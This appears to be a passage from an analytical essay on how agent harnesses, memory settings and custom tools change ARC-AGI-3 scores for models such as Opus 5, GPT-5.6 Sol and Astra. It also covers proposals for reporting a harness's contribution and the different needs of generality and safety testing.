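An older model reached similar scores with other harnesses. Strands Agents, a company that offers software for building agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 finished every level with its harness. The harness stored the history of each game in a log file and gave the model a shell, file search and Python. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts, about 29 per game.

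Strands compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, which comes from the semi-private games. But Strands mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, so the two scores almost certainly come from different sets of games. The harness may well have made a large difference, but the gap between these scores doesn't measure it. A closer baseline is The Decoder's report that models had solved six of the 25 public games in official testing when Opus 5 appeared. TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, but doesn't say which set of games Nvidia used.

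Strands says its harness is the same minimal one that its customers use. The general agent loop may be the same, but the published code also contains a program written for ARC-AGI-3. This program keeps the current board in one file, gives the model the format for the benchmark's actions and runs those actions in batches. Including that format could disqualify the harness under Chollet's rule. The result is useful evidence of what Opus 5 can do with a computer on games that anyone can study in advance, but weak evidence of how it would do without a computer or on games the harness's designers had never seen.

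### One interface for every model

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. People tested at its centre get no strategy guide. If engineers can study the games and write a harness for them, a model's score partly reflects the engineers' work. Giving every model the same simple interface removes that advantage and makes differences in scores easier to attribute to the models. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general intelligence should be able to manage its own notes, and the prompt states what will be kept. Astra made use of this by developing a compact notation for objects, positions and unfinished plans.

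The *ARC-AGI-3* paper supports this policy with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses using three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concludes that gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder describes TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar. But according to the paper, TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked on, so the example seems to show that a harness can help a lot on one new game and not at all on another.

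The main objection is that the same interface can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a low score for Sol in the Standard harness may partly reflect a mismatch with its training, as described earlier. Under ARC Prize's policy, the procedure should be the same for people and machines, but a person remembers what they were thinking one move ago without having to write it down.

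The boundary of the minimal interface is also unclear. ARC Prize gives models no tools, but accepts in its paper that a developer may run tools behind its own API, where testers can't see them. If OpenAI made compaction automatic there, Sol's official score could rise without ARC Prize changing its code. ARC Prize predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will move behind the API, as step-by-step reasoning did.

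### The settings a model was trained with

OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use the model. ChatGPT and Codex both retain reasoning and compact long conversations, and any developer can switch these features on. Neither feature contains a hint about ARC-AGI-3. On this view, the Standard harness mainly takes away part of how the model normally works, rather than outside help. The rerun strengthens the argument because the model scored higher with its usual settings and used far fewer tokens.

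If each company picks its own settings, though, a ranking compares those choices as well as the models. Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" but accepted it in order to test models properly. The developer also knows which settings favour its model and has a reason to choose them. According to TNW, OpenAI sent journalists a draft with a score of 98.6% for Astra and then published 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. The difference is less than one game, but a developer that can choose among settings after seeing the results will tend to report the highest score. Testers also can't read the reasoning that the adapter carries forward, so they have to trust that part of the process.

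Chollet's distinction between general and custom-made help does not fully settle which configuration to score, because general help can also change the result. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested a general agent built on OpenAI's Codex in three quite different environments, including ARC-AGI-3. He changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple program then reminded it of its goal and told it to continue. This change was not specific to any game, but it raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and effort.

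An agent that Rodionov had organised specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent, even with GPT-5.6 Sol, though it had no extra information about the rules. He then changed the general agent so that a program, instead of the model, restarted the game after each loss. The instructions had already told the model how to do this, but the change closed about 34–60% of the gap. Specialised help can therefore raise scores without containing any solutions. Rodionov cautions that the better-scoring agents also cost more to run, so some of their advantage may come from extra computation.

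### No score for the model alone

Some researchers reject the search for a single correct harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and harness together as what a benchmark measures, as do Zhang and colleagues in their comparison of coding harnesses. ARC Prize's table, for example, lists twelve scores for Astra, from 17.5% to 99.9%. All of them are valid measurements of the same weights under different configurations, so a statement such as "Astra scores 62.7%" is incomplete unless it also names the harness.

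This view describes the evidence accurately, but people still have to choose models. A company may want to use a new model in its own harness, which no benchmark has tested. Scores for other pairs of model and harness help that company only if some part of the result carries over. Zhang and colleagues accept this point and write that a comparison of models has to isolate what the model contributes, either by fixing one disclosed harness or by varying the harness on purpose.

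Testing many pairs of models and harnesses is also expensive. ARC Prize's twelve semi-private runs of Astra cost about $359,000 in total, with two harnesses and one attempt at each setting. Adding a few more models and harnesses would raise the total into the millions.

### When the question is danger

Organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test whether models could help to cause serious harm. For that purpose, underestimating a model is usually worse than overestimating it. A criminal can give a model a shell, a log of past attempts and as much time as they can afford, rather than a minimal interface, so the most relevant score is the highest one that somebody could reach with realistic tools.

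If the ARC-AGI-3 games had measured a dangerous skill, anyone who relied on Sol's 7.8% from the minimal test in July would have missed what two ordinary settings could add. Tools may add still more. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights and predict patrols, then checked their predictions against the game. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the human players had no code interpreter. That makes the results a poor comparison with human performance, but it isn't a reason to leave them out of a risk assessment.

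Nobody can prove they have found a model's highest score. Adding one sentence to a prompt changed Rodionov's results by several points, and a more skilful tester might have found a better sentence. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Two models' best scores are also hard to compare unless the testers put similar effort into both. ARC Prize has good reason to exclude custom-made harnesses when it measures generality, but a safety evaluator can't exclude them if an attacker could build one. Tests of generality and tests of safety therefore need different scores, even when they use the same games.

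### Testing the reporting proposals on GPT-5.6 Sol

Researchers have proposed several ways to publish scores so that readers can see what the harness contributed. Sol's 7.8% is useful for comparing these proposals because OpenAI later found out why it was so low.

ARC Prize now reports two scores, one for each harness. If it had done so in July, readers would have seen straight away that Sol's result depended heavily on how the harness managed its memory. Reporting both scores is the easiest proposal to follow, and it keeps a common test for every company beside one that allows for their differences. But it doesn't show what causes the gap between the scores, because the adapter changes at least two things at once. The test used for the Provider Adapter column also differs somewhat from one developer to another.

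Zhang and colleagues propose attaching a Harness Card to every score. The card describes the harness in seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, checks on the model's output, and permissions. The context layer of Sol's card would have listed the 175,000-character limit, the dropped messages and the discarded reasoning. That would have pointed readers to the right details without showing that they made a 25-point difference on the public games. ARC Prize's benchmarking code was already public in July, as The Decoder noted, but Sol's score still surprised OpenAI.

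A more demanding proposal is to state how much of the task the harness did. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, define three levels for a test in which a model collects trade records from an unreliable service:

- **L0:** the harness repeats failed requests, removes duplicates, works through the pages and submits the result. The model only fills in a template.
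- **L1:** the harness handles the pages and writes the final file. The model decides whether to retry or skip when a request fails.
- **L2:** the model does everything.

At L0, two leading models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The original grader made this worse by checking only the form of the answer, not its content, so invented records scored as well as real ones. To separate the models, the researchers had to both move to L2 and compare the records with the correct ones. Eight models then scored from 0.974 to zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

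They conclude more generally that a score is evidence about the model only if the model makes every decision the benchmark is meant to measure. Otherwise, they say, testers should either let the model make those decisions or attribute the score to the whole system.

ARC Prize says its games measure exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. The model makes all those decisions in both harnesses, and the adapter changes only how it remembers them. By this rule, Astra's 99.9% can count as the model's score unless ARC Prize also means to test note-keeping. Rodionov's restart program is harder to classify because it takes over a minor decision about play.

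A higher level doesn't always isolate the skill of interest, either. At L2, a weak model can make sensible decisions and still score zero because it fails to copy a long list of records. Sol's official score has a similar problem if the model could solve a game but didn't write adequate notes.

Tests that run every model in every harness come closest to identifying the cause of a failure. *When Agents Fail* runs four models in four harnesses and records the valid completion rate, which is the share of attempts that end normally and produce something to grade, whether or not it is correct. A crash points to a different problem from a wrong answer. The researchers then look for pairs that do unusually badly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's average rate across all harnesses is 90%, a harness's average across all models is 80%, and the average across all pairs is 85%. If the pairing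 had no effect of its own, that model in that harness should have a rate of 90 + 80 − 85 = 85%. A rate of 70% would suggest a problem with the pairing.

Valid completion would not have revealed Sol's problem, though, because a model that has forgotten the rules can keep making legal moves until it runs out, and the game then ends normally. The researchers' second measure, fit, would have revealed it. Fit is the score a model earns from valid attempts in one harness divided by its best score in any harness tested. If all of OpenAI's public runs were valid, the official harness had a fit of 35 out of 100 for Sol (13.3 divided by 38.3). For Astra at maximum effort on the semi-private games, the fit was 64. The official harness therefore seems to have reduced Sol's score by a larger share than Astra's, although the two figures come from different games.

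The smallest crossed test that Zhang and colleagues recommend has two models and two harnesses, and ARC Prize has published three of the four scores it needs. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra, at maximum effort, scored 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at the same effort, but Sol's semi-private score is missing. If that score were close to Sol's 38.3% on the public games, Astra would lead by about 60 points with the adapter and 55 with the Standard harness, so the choice of harness would hardly affect the comparison. If it were much higher, the Standard harness would have exaggerated Astra's lead. Running Sol again with only one of OpenAI's two settings switched on would also show whether losing its reasoning or losing its history lowered its score more.
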